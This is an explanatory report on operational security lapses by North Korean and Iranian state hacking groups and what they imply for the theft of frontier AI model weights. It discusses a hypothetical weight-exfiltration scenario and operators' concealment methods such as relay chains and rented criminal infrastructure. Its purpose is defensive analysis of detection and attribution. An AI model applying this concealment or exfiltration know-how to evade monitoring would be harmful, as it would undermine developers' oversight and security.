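# Operational security lapses that exposed North Korean and Iranian hackers, and what they imply for the theft of AI model weights

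## Who the operators are and what counts as a lapse

North Korea and Iran both run state hacking services. North Korean operators, the people who carry out the intrusions, steal cryptocurrency as well as secrets. Iranian operators mostly spy on governments, companies and the regime's critics, and occasionally commit sabotage. To keep doing this work, they need operational security, the habits that keep hackers' identities, tools and activity hidden. Operators from both countries have broken those habits many times. They have left servers open for anyone to browse, reused the same email account across operations, and infected their own computers with password-stealing malware. Researchers and prosecutors have used these lapses to learn about the groups in detail, and sometimes to find operators' real names.

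The record of lapses is also used to argue that North Korean and Iranian hackers are too careless to steal the weights of a frontier AI model without someone noticing, even once they are inside the developer's network. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Frontier models are the most capable in existence, so a state that stole the weights of one would get the product of an enormous investment without making that investment. Whether the argument holds depends on what the lapses exposed and when.

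### North Korea's services

*Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026), a joint study by the security companies Kudelski Security and Sekoia, reports that two agencies lead North Korea's hacking. The General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, a military intelligence service that older accounts call the Reconnaissance General Bureau, commands the most capable units. The National Intelligence Agency is the secret police, and was the Ministry of State Security until June 2026. Its hackers mainly pursue defectors and activists.

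Clifford and colleagues write that the regime keeps reshuffling the units under the bureau so that the agencies compete for Kim Jong Un's favour. They note that this complicates attribution, the work of establishing which group, state or person was behind an intrusion. The date of the bureau's latest overhaul is also unclear. Clifford and colleagues place the push for it after a constitutional change in March 2026, while Grey Dynamics' *North Korean Intel Reorg* puts it in 2025.

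For years outsiders used one name, Lazarus, for the hackers behind much of this activity, including the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. Clifford and colleagues now divide Lazarus into six sub-clusters: TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. CryptoCore and Jade Sleet are after only money, which North Korean hackers have stolen in large sums, including $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. A blunder that an older source attributes to "Lazarus" may therefore have been made by any of several teams with different jobs and possibly different standards of care.

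Kimsuky, which also belongs to the bureau, collects political and military intelligence. Some specialists consider it a "mega-cluster" with several branches. Its operators rely heavily on personas, false identities with their own accounts and history. In August 2026, for example, they posed as the organisers of a cybersecurity conference in Seoul and invited a Ukrainian security expert to speak (Antoniuk, 2026, *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war*). The first email gave genuine details of the event, offered to pay for travel and contained nothing malicious. The South Korean firm that studied the campaign found that most of the attacks it observed failed.

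The hackers behind Contagious Interview, a long-running campaign, pose as recruiters and get software developers to run malicious code during a fake job interview. Developers remain a favourite target, and AhnLab's *June 2026 Threat Trend Report on APT Groups* (2026) lists the code-hosting site GitHub, the package library npm and the editor VS Code among the tools that North Korean hackers use against them.

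Alongside the hackers, thousands of North Korean IT workers hold remote jobs under false identities. They send their salaries home, and some use their access to steal. These workers are relevant to theft from technology companies because they already have logins and don't need to break in.

The IT workers and the intruders also share equipment. North Korea has only 2,325 internet addresses, compared with roughly 345 million in China, so its operators go online through relays abroad. Clifford and colleagues matched twelve of the IT workers' addresses to ones other researchers had recorded in Contagious Interview, and a thirteenth to the Bybit theft. The addresses are exit points of virtual private networks, services that hide where a connection starts. Strangers can share an exit point, so a single match proves little, but thirteen are harder to explain by chance.

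### Iran's services

Iran divides its hacking between the Ministry of Intelligence and Security and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army. The hacking group MuddyWater belongs to the ministry, according to a joint statement by CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), the FBI, US Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. MITRE ATT&CK's *MuddyWater* (2018, last updated May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, gives the same assessment. MuddyWater has spied on governments, telecommunications companies, and oil and gas firms since at least 2017.

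Charming Kitten, also called APT35, works for the Revolutionary Guards. It targets academics, journalists and officials with fake LinkedIn profiles, long email conversations and copies of login pages. MITRE ATT&CK's *Magic Hound* (2018), its entry for the group, says only that the group "likely" acts for the Guards. DomainTools, a company that studies internet domains, relies on leaked internal records to place the group in the Guards' Intelligence Organization.

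War has since disrupted both services. In late February 2026, the United States and Israel struck senior figures in both. A week later, in *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*, Fokker and Fernández Provecho (2026) judged that the strikes had heavily degraded Iran's cyber capabilities, but warned that a lack of visible activity did not mean Iran was unable to attack. They could not establish which operators were still active. Pre-war descriptions of either service's habits may not fit its current operators.

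### One group, several names

Each security company has its own names for the groups it tracks. Microsoft names them after weather, using Sleet for North Korea and Sandstorm for Iran. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) introduced NEPTUNE and ION for the same two countries. By November, Reddy (2026) was using the new system in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, which describes attacks on cryptocurrency firms by MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a cluster Google had previously called UNC1069 or MASAN. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* points out that the industry had agreed on a shared list of equivalent names only in 2025.

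| Group | Service behind it | Main work | Some other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus and its offshoots | General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau (North Korea) | Theft of cryptocurrency, espionage | TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, Jade Sleet and CryptoCore for parts of it |
| Kimsuky | General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau (North Korea) | Espionage | TA406 and TA408 for two branches |
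| Contagious Interview crews | North Korean, with links to the fake IT workers | Attacks on software developers | Famous Chollima, in some companies' usage |
| MuddyWater | Ministry of Intelligence and Security (Iran) | Espionage | Seedworm, Mango Sandstorm, MUDDY ION |
| Charming Kitten | Revolutionary Guards (Iran) | Espionage through personas | APT35, Magic Hound, Mint Sandstorm, RICH ION |

The equivalents are approximate. Google's analysts explain that "no two organizations have the exact same visibility", so each company defines a group by the part of its activity that the company can see. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT42*, for example, treats that Iranian group as distinct from Charming Kitten despite overlaps in behaviour and software. Google also keeps separate names for the two, but DomainTools treats them as one. A document that exposes "APT35" may or may not expose the people Google calls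 APT42, and any count of a group's mistakes is uncertain for the same reason.

### What an operator has to hide

A typical intrusion begins with a persona, which the operator uses to persuade someone to open a file or run a program that installs malware. The malware connects to a command server, from which operators control it and to which they often send stolen data. Copying that data out of the victim's network is called exfiltration. Some operators use separate servers for these functions. According to MITRE ATT&CK, MuddyWater has fetched its scripts from one command server and sent data back to another.

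Operators may also use an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, keys and browser data from a computer. Criminals spread infostealers widely and trade the stolen data, some of which comes from other hackers' computers. Clifford and colleagues found profiles of North Korean IT workers in this data, along with the instructions that new recruits receive.

The operator therefore has to conceal the accounts behind the persona, the rented servers, the workstation, and the office. A lapse is a failure to keep one of these hidden or separate from the others. For example, an email address can expose its owner if he uses it both to register a command server and to sign up for something under his own name.

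Some operators want to be noticed, so visibility alone does not count as a lapse. CyberAv3ngers, a persona of the Revolutionary Guards, broke into industrial controllers at water plants and other sites and often put anti-Israel messages on them, because publicity was the purpose. An intrusion in early 2026 looked like the work of a ransomware gang, but Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) links it to MuddyWater, with moderate confidence, through a code-signing certificate and command servers. If that is right, the operators accepted that the victim would notice something and tried to make it look like a ransomware attack.

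Leaked files are a borderline case. When a colleague or rival publishes an office's records, the operators exposed may have done nothing careless, but the records can still show how carefully the office worked.

### Stopped, noticed or named

In a hypothetical case, an operator enters an AI developer's network on 1 March. On 10 March he starts copying the weights to a rented server abroad, a little each night, and finishes on 30 March.

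Suppose an engineer becomes suspicious of the night-time traffic on 12 March and cuts the connection, leaving the operator with a useless fragment. The developer has prevented the theft, but only because the engineer noticed the traffic in time.

Suppose instead that nobody looks until an audit on 20 May, when the developer notices the theft. Detection here means that the victim, or someone who warns the victim, notices an intrusion, so the dwell time, from entry to detection, is 80 days. By then the thief has had a complete copy of the weights for seven weeks. The developer can close the hole and warn the authorities, but it cannot get the weights back.

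The following winter, a researcher finds the rented server, which the operator forgot to lock. A settings file contains an email address, which leads to an old job profile and then to an office in Pyongyang. Identifying the thief in this way is attribution. It may lead to an indictment, but it doesn't change who holds the weights. Without the audit, the developer would have first learned of the theft from the researcher's call, so detection and attribution would have come at the same time, too late.

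The operator in this story was careless, but his carelessness did not help the developer because he made the mistake outside the developer's systems. A company can monitor its own machines for odd logins and large outgoing transfers, but not a rented server in another country or an operator's private mailbox. Outsiders usually find the lapses there, and at unpredictable times.

A lapse can still help the victim in time, in two ways. A researcher may find the open server while the copying is under way and warn the victim. Or a lapse in an old operation may give defenders a list of addresses and file fingerprints, which their monitoring tools will flag if the operator uses them again. Operators do reuse infrastructure; MITRE ATT&CK records, for example, that MuddyWater has reused domains dating back to October 2025. The second way is the better hope for a developer, since it does not depend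 on a researcher happening to find the server during the theft.

Defenders also often detect attacks without being able to tell who was behind them. South Korea's military recorded some 19,000 attempted cyberattacks in 2025, nearly all of them aimed at getting administrator access to websites, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (2026). Its Cyber Operations Command said it still had difficulty identifying the attackers, who forge addresses and work through foreign servers.

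### The inference

Set out in steps, the argument from carelessness goes like this:

1. The North Korean and Iranian groups are careless.
2. Careless intruders get noticed.
3. They get noticed soon enough to matter.

It follows that these groups could not steal a frontier model's weights without the developer noticing in time, even after breaking in.

DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) recalls that analysts long saw Charming Kitten as "the loud ones", who kept recycling the same code and lures, until leaked files showed a more organised operation. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe MuddyWater's move from off-the-shelf remote-access tools to its own malware as a deliberate shift toward operational security, yet the group also reused domains. A group can evidently improve one habit and neglect another, so a report that calls a group careless should specify which habits it means.

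That question matters most for the second premise. In the first premise, "careless" mostly describes how operators protect their own identities, because the famous slips were failures of that kind. The second premise holds only if operators are also careless inside someone else's network. A hurried or badly trained operator could well be sloppy at both, but that needs its own evidence, and a server that North Korean operators left unsecured does not provide it.

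What counts as soon enough depends on what the thief took. A company that loses passwords can change them. A thief who takes cryptocurrency still has to launder it while others watch. In 2024, probable North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from the blockchain project Munchables and then returned it because, according to Clifford and colleagues, they had trouble laundering it. A company that loses model weights has no such second chance, because anyone with a complete copy needs only computers to run it on. Soon enough then means before the last piece leaves the network, or at least before enough has left to be useful.

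The argument can carry some weight even if none of its premises is certain, but each doubtful premise weakens it further. If each of the three had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold would be about 51 percent. The conclusion would be at least that likely, since a developer with good monitoring might catch a careful intruder as well as a sloppy one. In that case, though, the thief would have been caught mainly because of the developer's defences, not the thief's own lapses. RAND, an American research institute, grades such defences by the attackers they can withstand.

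## Servers left open and infrastructure used twice

Hackers need servers that their victims' computers can reach, and these servers will usually respond to anyone else on the internet too, so researchers search for machines that behave like command servers. When an operator has forgotten to lock one, they copy what is on it. Other discoveries start when an operator's VPN fails and his real IP address appears in a log.

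### How researchers search

Companies such as Hunt.io run scanners that try to connect to huge numbers of internet addresses and record the responses. The record for each address may include the title of its web page, the fingerprint of the key it uses for remote logins, and its certificate, a file that a website presents to prove its name. The server sends this information to anyone who connects, so the scanner doesn't have to break in.

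A hacker who wants a victim's computer to download a tool may start a small web server in the folder that holds it. The simplest web server programs show anyone who connects a list of everything in the folder, which is called an open directory. A similar accident happens with databases. Some cloud services let programs read and write a database directly over the internet and rely on its owner to set rules for who can see what, but some owners never set them.

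Researchers can then pivot from an open server, which means using one known trace to find others belonging to the same group. The most precise trace is a file's hash, a short string computed from its contents. Every copy of a file has the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. A researcher who finds an unusual tool on one server can search an archive of open directories for its hash to find other servers that held the same tool.

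Investigators can also pivot from certificates, as Hunt.io did with Dark Scepter, a hacking group that overlaps with the Iranian group APT34. Dark Scepter had put its command domains behind Cloudflare, a service that relays traffic so that visitors see Cloudflare's address instead of the real server's. But a certificate lists the domains it covers, and Hunt.io found one of the group's domains on a certificate at an address outside Cloudflare. The web page there was titled "Wonders Above", and a search for other pages with that odd title turned up two more servers.

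A match is more informative when the shared trait is rare. An unusual page title or a custom tool may point to one group. A hosting company has thousands of unrelated customers, so a shared host is weak evidence by itself and is mainly useful for supporting other evidence.

### From FMAPP.exe to two more servers

Hunt.io worked through a longer chain in *Iranian APT Infrastructure in Focus*, an account of Iranian hackers' servers in early 2026:

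1. Hunt.io already listed a server at the hosting firm NameCheap as MuddyWater's on 20 February. The server had an open directory containing thousands of files.
2. One of the files was FMAPP.exe, which Hunt.io describes as a proxy program that operators use to tunnel their traffic through another machine.
3. Hunt.io searched its archive for the file's hash. The search returned one address that nobody had reported before, a server at the hosting firm Hosterdaddy.
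4. The Hosterdaddy server had an open directory too, which stayed open until 26 February. Among its files was reset.ps1, a script that installs malware. The script contacts a third server, where Hunt.io found login pages for Tsundere, software for running a botnet, a network of infected computers under remote control.

Other evidence besides the hash supports the link to the Hosterdaddy server. The server held attack tools and files about an engineering company in the United Arab Emirates, a plausible MuddyWater target. MITRE ATT&CK also lists NameCheap and Hosterdaddy as the group's preferred hosts. The link to the Tsundere server is weaker. Malware on MuddyWater's machine communicated with that server, but someone who had merely rented the malware would leave the same trace.

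Hunt.io's file may have been a harmless program. WatchGuard, another security company, describes a MuddyWater attack that used fmapp.exe, a legitimate audio utility from Fortemedia. The attackers placed a malicious file, fmapp.dll, beside the utility so that it would load their code. If Hunt.io's file was the same utility, its hash could also turn up on servers that have nothing to do with Iran. The search returned only one new address, and that server was full of attack tools, so the conclusion is probably still right. But researchers who use a file's hash to find more of a group's servers should first check that the file belongs to the hackers.

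On 2 March, Hunt.io's scanner also found Sliver, a freely available program for controlling hacked computers, running on the Hosterdaddy server. Sliver was visible for one day, and Hunt.io could not tell whether MuddyWater was operating it.

### What the Hosterdaddy server held

On 4 March the research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel published its own analysis of the server, *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). The files included three command programs that the operators had built themselves. A short summary of the findings by Securitricks, also titled *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), lists them as KeyC2, PersianC2 and ArenaC2. It puts the targets in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States, and notes that the operators were quick to adopt exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) published by others.

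The security company JUMPSEC found lists of Israeli internet addresses, code comments in Farsi and a program for guessing Outlook webmail passwords in the same material. The operators had also aimed exploits at FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls. They had left the server's command history, a record of the commands typed on it, which showed an operator testing whether the server accepted connections on a port that one piece of malware used. This was much stronger evidence linking the malware to the server than the use of the same hosting company would be.

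These files gave outsiders an unusually full picture of an intelligence service's operation. By the time outsiders found them, the password guesser had already opened more than 180 email accounts at two Egyptian companies, and the server held passport scans and payroll records from an airline's office in Riyadh. The victims could still change passwords and remove the intruders, but they could not undo the theft of the documents.

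Organisations that MuddyWater had not yet attacked stood to gain more. SOC Prime, which turns such reports into rules for monitoring software, advised them to watch for the recovered tools and to restrict unexplained outgoing traffic on port 1269, which one of the group's command programs used. Such advice is useful only while the group keeps using the same tools and ports.

MuddyWater's operators kept using much of what researchers had exposed. JUMPSEC found a new installer compiled on 11 March, updated malware from 16 March, and a malicious document that was still contacting the group's infrastructure on 20 March, more than two weeks after Ctrl-Alt-Intel's report. The operators may have been careless, lacked the time to rebuild, or judged that most targets would never read the report. A defender who had loaded the published indicators into a monitoring system had a real chance of catching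 them.

Some of the group's newer malware is harder to block by address. The script reset.ps1, found in the open directory, installs a program that JUMPSEC named ChainShell. ChainShell looks up the address of its command server in a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, instead of carrying a fixed address. The operators can change the entry whenever they lose a server, and no hosting company can take the contract down.

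### A botnet that probably had nothing to do with the state

Eight days before Ctrl-Alt-Intel's report, Hunt.io came across another open directory, on a server inside Iran. *Iranian Botnet Exposed via Open Directory* describes 449 files in 59 subfolders, recorded on 24 February 2026. The server's certificate led to 14 other addresses, seven in Finland and seven at Iranian internet providers. Together with the original server, they formed a relay network of 15 machines. A search for the certificate's domain then found another server in London with a different certificate.

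The command history showed that the operator first set up tunnels to get around Iran's internet censorship, perhaps to sell access to them. Then he built tools to flood other machines with traffic and used them on a game server. Finally, he wrote software for a botnet, including a script that could log in to 500 machines at once with a list of stolen passwords and install his program on each.

Hunt.io concluded that the operator was not a state group, despite the Iranian provider, Farsi comments and attack tools. The targets had no political pattern and the tools were functional but unsophisticated, so Hunt.io judged that the operator was after money or had a personal motive. The case shows how much investigators can learn from a single certificate, but it is not evidence about the discipline of Iran's intelligence services.

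Hunt.io's account doesn't mention any warning to the owners of the machines on the password list. It notes that infected machines would keep trying to reconnect after losing contact with their command server, so shutting down the exposed server would not have cleaned them.

### Charming Kitten's training videos

Iranian operators had made a similar mistake years earlier. In 2020 IBM's X-Force researchers found a misconfigured server with about 40 gigabytes of files belonging to a group they call ITG18, which overlaps with Charming Kitten. The files included nearly five hours of screen recordings, apparently made to train other operators.

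In some of the videos, an operator demonstrated how to take over an email account and download its contents, using accounts the group had set up for the purpose. In others, he was working through the real accounts of a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy. The videos also showed that when a site asked for a second proof of identity after the password, he moved on to another account.

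The recordings let outsiders see almost exactly what an operator saw while working. The two naval victims had already lost data by the time IBM saw the recordings, so even an immediate warning could only have limited further damage. The lesson about the second login step was more useful to people the group had not yet reached.

### An unprotected database and an address in China

In 2025 someone on LinkedIn invited an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX to work on a marketplace for digital collectibles. The offer resembled known scams, so the employee reported it to the company's security team. According to BitMEX's *Beyond the Pond Phish*, the sender then shared a private GitHub repository. Running the project would have downloaded and executed malware from the attackers' server.

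The security team downloaded the malware and analyzed it. Parts of it matched BeaverTail, a known North Korean program for stealing credentials, and inactive code in the repository pointed to a domain that other researchers had linked to Lazarus. A new component was sending details of each infected computer to a database at Supabase, a cloud service. Developers often forget to restrict access to such databases, so BitMEX's researchers tried to read this one and retrieved 37 records.

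Some of the computers were the attackers' own. Usernames such as "Victor" and "GHOST72" appeared repeatedly in what looked like test runs. Victor nearly always connected through Touch VPN, a commercial service, but one record showed an address belonging to the Chinese operator China Mobile in the city of Jiaxing. BitMEX believes Victor forgot to use his VPN and exposed his original address. Its later tally for the same computer lists two China Mobile connections and twelve through Touch VPN.

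The address suggests that someone was developing or testing the malware from China, where North Korean operators are known to work. It doesn't identify the person, and by itself it could just as well point to a Chinese hacker. The malware and the domain provide the link to North Korea. BitMEX also charted when the test machines were active and found a regular gap between about 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. Pyongyang time. That suggests fixed shifts, though on an odd schedule, with work through the night and the main break in the evening.

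The malware failed against BitMEX because the employee recognised the approach. The team found the open database only afterwards.

The database could have been much more useful to other victims. From 14 May 2025, BitMEX ran a program that regularly queried it and logged new infections, eventually collecting 856 entries from 174 combinations of username and computer. Each entry contained a username, a computer name, an internet address and a time, which might have been enough to trace some victims while the attackers were still in their machines. BitMEX says it wanted to profile the victims and spot new mistakes by the operators, and its account does not mention warning anyone. The program gave an outsider a nearly live view of a North Korean campaign, which could have led to timely detection if someone had passed the information on.

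### How a dropped VPN reveals a home address

Victor's slip was a simple case, with one VPN between him and the database. Operators on more important jobs use several intermediate machines. According to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, North Korean operators first connect to relay servers they control, which Mandiant calls operational relay boxes, and then go through a commercial VPN to the victim, so the victim's logs contain only the VPN's shared address.

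The arrangement can fail in two places. If the operator skips the VPN, or it disconnects without his noticing, the victim's logs contain the relay's address, which may lead investigators to the relay and to other intrusions that used it. If he connects to the relay straight from his office, the relay's connection records contain the office's address. An investigator with both sets of records can trace the path from the victim to the office. Many VPN programs can block all traffic if the connection drops, but only if the user has turned that setting on.

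Mandiant investigated the attack on JumpCloud, an American company whose software lets businesses manage their employees' accounts and devices. It reported that North Korean operators had skipped the last VPN hop on "many occasions", sometimes while working inside a victim's network (quoted in The Hacker News, 2023). It had also seen the group behind the attack, which it calls UNC4899, connect directly to a relay from a block of North Korean IP addresses. Duo gives the location as Ryugyong-dong, a district of Pyongyang. In another incident, the operators briefly logged in to a Pyongyang address from one of their own intermediate machines. Mandiant took the short connection as a sign that they had made a mistake.

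These addresses are much stronger evidence than BitMEX's, because China Mobile has hundreds of millions of customers, whereas North Korea has so few internet addresses that hardly anyone outside the state could be using one. An outsider might conceivably have hacked a computer in Pyongyang and used it to connect, but would have had to do so several times, for only moments each time.

The victims had noticed the intrusion before Mandiant published its account of the Pyongyang addresses on 24 July 2023. The intruders struck JumpCloud on 22 June. On 27 June, Mandiant, working for one of JumpCloud's customers, found a malicious script that had arrived through JumpCloud's software, SC Media reports. On 5 July, JumpCloud issued an advisory about replacing customers' access keys.

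Other evidence had pointed to North Korea before Mandiant's. Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023) reported on 21 July that two other security companies, SentinelOne and CrowdStrike, had both blamed a North Korean group. SentinelOne had traced the addresses and domains in the case to servers from earlier North Korean campaigns through what it called "trivial pivots". The operators had therefore exposed themselves twice, by reusing infrastructure and by letting their VPN fail, though neither mistake is known to have led to the breach's discovery. The intruders reached fewer than five of JumpCloud's more than 200,000 customers, and this narrow targeting may have helped to limit the number of alarms.

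The FBI had described a similar slip after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. In January 2015 its director, James Comey, said the hackers had generally used proxy servers to send threatening emails and post online, but had connected directly several times, either because they forgot or because of a technical problem. This let the FBI see IP addresses that Comey said only North Koreans used. The FBI didn't publish the addresses at the time, and some security specialists remained unconvinced.

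Sony learned of the attack without the FBI's help the previous November, when the hackers wiped much of its network and announced themselves on employees' screens. By then they had already copied large amounts of email and unreleased films, so in this case attribution mattered for diplomacy and sanctions but could not protect the data.

### When several hackers use the same servers

Pivoting from one server to another assumes that the same group uses both, which is risky when operators rent services that criminals also use. MuddyWater, which has also posed as a ransomware gang, increasingly does this. Check Point Research (2026) describes how Iranian groups rely more and more on criminal tools and services, which gives them ready-made software and makes attribution harder.

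JUMPSEC assesses that MuddyWater is a customer of TAG-150, a Russian-speaking group that rents out malware and the servers to run it. TAG-150's customers share one command domain, and account details in each customer's copy of the malware distinguish them. The hackers behind the LeakNet ransomware operation use the same code and domain. A company that finds the malware on its network therefore knows which product the intruder rented, but not who the intruder is.

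Suppose ten customers use such a platform equally and one of them is MuddyWater. An investigator who blamed Iran based only on the shared domain would be right about one time in ten. To do better, the investigator would need evidence that distinguishes MuddyWater from the other nine customers.

JUMPSEC looked for evidence of that kind. On the Hosterdaddy server, it found TAG-150's software alongside Farsi comments and Israeli target lists. It also cited a code-signing certificate, which developers use to vouch for their programs, in the name of "Amy Cherne". The certificate had been used to sign both a tool that several companies attribute to MuddyWater and an installer whose account details matched other samples of the rented malware. JUMPSEC has high confidence that the Hosterdaddy server was MuddyWater's, somewhat less confidence that another command server, which does not appear in the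 exposed files, was too, and low confidence that the shared domain belongs to MuddyWater alone.

Researchers disagree about how much such evidence proves. Check Point had written that the shared certificates did not necessarily make MuddyWater a customer of the platform. JUMPSEC replied that the server and account details settle the question. k3yp0d (2026), in *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly*, takes a position in between, seeing a strong connection between the criminals and MuddyWater but not treating them as the same people. The pseudonymous researcher had access to SentinelOne's data from victims' computers, and describes Tsundere infections that led to hands-on activity from known MuddyWater servers, as well as MuddyWater intrusions in which the operators installed Tsundere by hand. This account is the most persuasive of the three because the victim data records what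 the operators did and not only what they had stored, but outsiders can't inspect that data.

Such mix-ups can also shift blame from one country to another. k3yp0d objects to a report by the security company Sysdig that attributed EtherRAT, a piece of Linux malware, to North Korea because of its techniques. Another company later described a Windows version of EtherRAT, but k3yp0d says it was Tsundere, a tool whose source code was for sale on a criminal forum. If k3yp0d is right, some reports of North Korean activity in this period, and some of the mistakes attributed to North Korean hackers, involve malware that anyone could buy.

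False matches matter less to a victim than to a prosecutor. A company that sees an unknown program contacting TAG-150's servers should disconnect the machine whether the group's customer is an Iranian spy or an extortionist. But if the company mistakes a spy for an ordinary criminal, it may clean one laptop and never check what else the intruder copied.

### Whether to publish, watch or warn

What researchers do after finding an open server largely determines whether the lapse helps anyone in time. Publishing the find gives every defender the new addresses but also alerts the operators. Silent Push, which tracks Lazarus, says that attackers routinely change their infrastructure after reading its posts, so it leaves key details out of the public versions and gives them to paying customers.

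Operators don't always react to exposure, as MuddyWater showed in March. This isn't unique to Iran. Fancy Bear, a Russian military intelligence group, kept using one server for more than 500 days after Ukraine's cyber emergency team publicly linked it to the group, according to HEAL Security. It also left a directory of 2,800 stolen government and military emails open on that server. Western governments regard Fancy Bear as highly capable, so an open directory is poor evidence that a group is incompetent in other respects.

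In January 2026 Group-IB found MuddyWater malware that received commands through a bot on the messaging service Telegram. By monitoring the bot, Group-IB's researchers could read the commands that operators sent to infected computers and see which tools they installed. They also found traces of the bot's use in late 2025, another sign of reuse. This is one of the few kinds of exposure that let outsiders follow an intrusion as it happens, but it helps the victim only if the researchers can identify the victim and someone there responds to their warning.

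ThreatRoundup's *A Crew Left Its Servers Open, Exposing Hospital and Law-Firm Targets* (2026) reports that, in a criminal case later that year, Hunt.io did notify CISA before publishing. Hunt.io had recovered 2,115 files from three open servers, including account data from a large American hospital system and a working key to a manufacturer's cloud storage. The hospital system had already lost data, but the manufacturer could still cancel its key if it remained active.

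Between November 2024 and April 2025, Hunt.io tracked domains and servers that posed as an academic organisation in Iraq and several invented British technology firms. *Track APT34-Like Infrastructure Before It Strikes* reports that the servers shared a login-key fingerprint and resembled earlier APT34 servers, but were not yet distributing malware. Because the operators had reused a key, defenders had months to block the addresses.

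Researchers who find servers early know less about what the servers are for. In August 2026 Group-IB identified new servers belonging to Tortoiseshell, an Iranian espionage group, including two in Britain named "uk1" and "uk2". Their purpose was unclear, and the names alone could not show whom the group was targeting (Antoniuk, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers expand infrastructure across Europe and Middle East, report says*). A British company could block both addresses right away, but it couldn't know whether it was a target or whether the group had other servers that nobody had found.

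## Reused accounts and documents that revealed real names

The address of a rented server usually identifies only the company that rents it out. To identify the hacker, investigators look for something the hacker used both for hacking and in ordinary life, such as an email account, a nickname or a laptop.

### How a persona leads to a person

When someone opens an email account, the provider often asks for a recovery address, a second account to which it can send a password reset. An operator setting up a persona may give an account he already has. Outsiders normally can't see that address, but police with a warrant can get it from the provider, along with login records that may show someone opened two accounts on the same device a few minutes apart.

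Researchers without warrants rely on traces they can find themselves. Some hackers use the same nickname for years, first on programming forums and later in their malware. Software also stores names that its users overlook. A PDF or Word file often has an author name in its metadata, the descriptive data saved with the text. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, may record the folder where the developer built the program, and on Windows that path often includes the developer's username. The username is sometimes generic, as in malware that Rapid7 analysed in 2026, where it was "pc".

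### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

The most detailed public case of this kind appears in *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement of more than 170 pages. Shields accused Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, of belonging to the team behind the attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. The evidence connects accounts used to target Sony with accounts in which Park used his own name, through a persona named Kim Hyon Woo.

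In September 2014 a Facebook user called "Andoson David" was sending malware disguised as nude photos of celebrities to targets connected to *The Interview*, Sony's comedy about Kim Jong Un. The profile was registered with a Gmail account, tty198410, which was also the backup address for another account, watsonhenny.

A practice email linked a third account, yardgen, to the other two. At 1:31 a.m. on 6 September, tty198410 received a genuine Facebook alert about a login from a new computer. Six hours later, yardgen sent tty198410 an almost identical message, but it was addressed to an actor in the film and its button had a different link. Shields concluded that the user had turned the alert into a phishing email and was testing it on himself.

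The email that apparently let the hackers into Sony came from a fourth account, bluehotrain. Shields connected that account to others through an invalid postal address that its user had entered when registering.

The recovery address for tty198410 was hyon_u, an account opened in 2007 under the name Kim Hyon Woo. The user of tty198410 gave the same name in 2013 when signing up with Rapid7, a security company that offers a tool for testing networks' defences. Rapid7 cut off the connection because it came from North Korea, but later accepted one from elsewhere. "Kim Hyon Woo" was also the name on two accounts that received passwords stolen by Brambul, a worm the group used. In March 2011, another of the persona's accounts received a list of hacked computers with 679 internet addresses. An antivirus company recognised 46 of the addresses from malware, some of it from a campaign against South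 Korea.

Shields thought Kim Hyon Woo was probably a cover name. But Park was a real employee of Chosun Expo, a front company that earned foreign currency for a North Korean hacking unit known as Lab 110. He spent about three years in the Chinese city of Dalian, programming for paying customers under his own name. In January 2011 his department head sent a customer Park's résumé, which included his photograph, date of birth and university.

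Park used four email accounts for this work, and probably shared them with colleagues. They were supposed to have nothing to do with Kim Hyon Woo. Shields found these links, among others:

| Trace | Link between the persona and Park's work accounts |
|---|---|
| Password-protected file, August 2013 | The file was in tty198410's online storage. The only other account with access was ttykim1018, one of the four work accounts. |
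| Address books | tty198410 and ttykim1018 had saved each other as contacts. Another work account had saved hyon_u. |
| Read receipts | ttykim1018 had 41 contacts but a read-receipt service set up for only two: tty198410 and surigaemind, a work account registered in Park's name. |
| Shared device | Someone registered an account called mrkimjin123 with tty198410 and opened both on one device. The user of surigaemind also called himself "Mr. Kim Jin". |
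| Proxymini, a program for relaying traffic | surigaemind emailed itself a copy on 6 March 2011. Ten days later, the persona received the list of hacked computers, which mentioned Proxymini. |
| A North Korean internet address | People used it to open work accounts, a Kim Hyon Woo account and the account that registered Chosun Expo's website. |

The password-protected file is probably the strongest of these links, because users of both accounts must have known the same password. Proxymini adds little, since anyone can download it. Shields also found a more direct slip, an email headed "From Jin Hyok" that someone sent in September 2012 through the same proxy service the group used to hide its hacking accounts.

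The operators tried to keep the two sets of accounts apart by using layers of aliases and different internet connections, and Shields wrote that they were "often successful." But they slipped a few times over several years, which was enough for an investigator with access to the providers' records to link the accounts, though an outsider would have seen very little.

The evidence also doesn't establish what Park himself did, because several people shared the accounts. One of them, who presented himself as a former North Korean diplomat, used watsonhenny in 2015 to arrange commodity shipments. Shields argued only that Park was either Kim Hyon Woo or one of the people with access to that persona's accounts. Either would make him part of the team if the records are right, but no court has tested the case.

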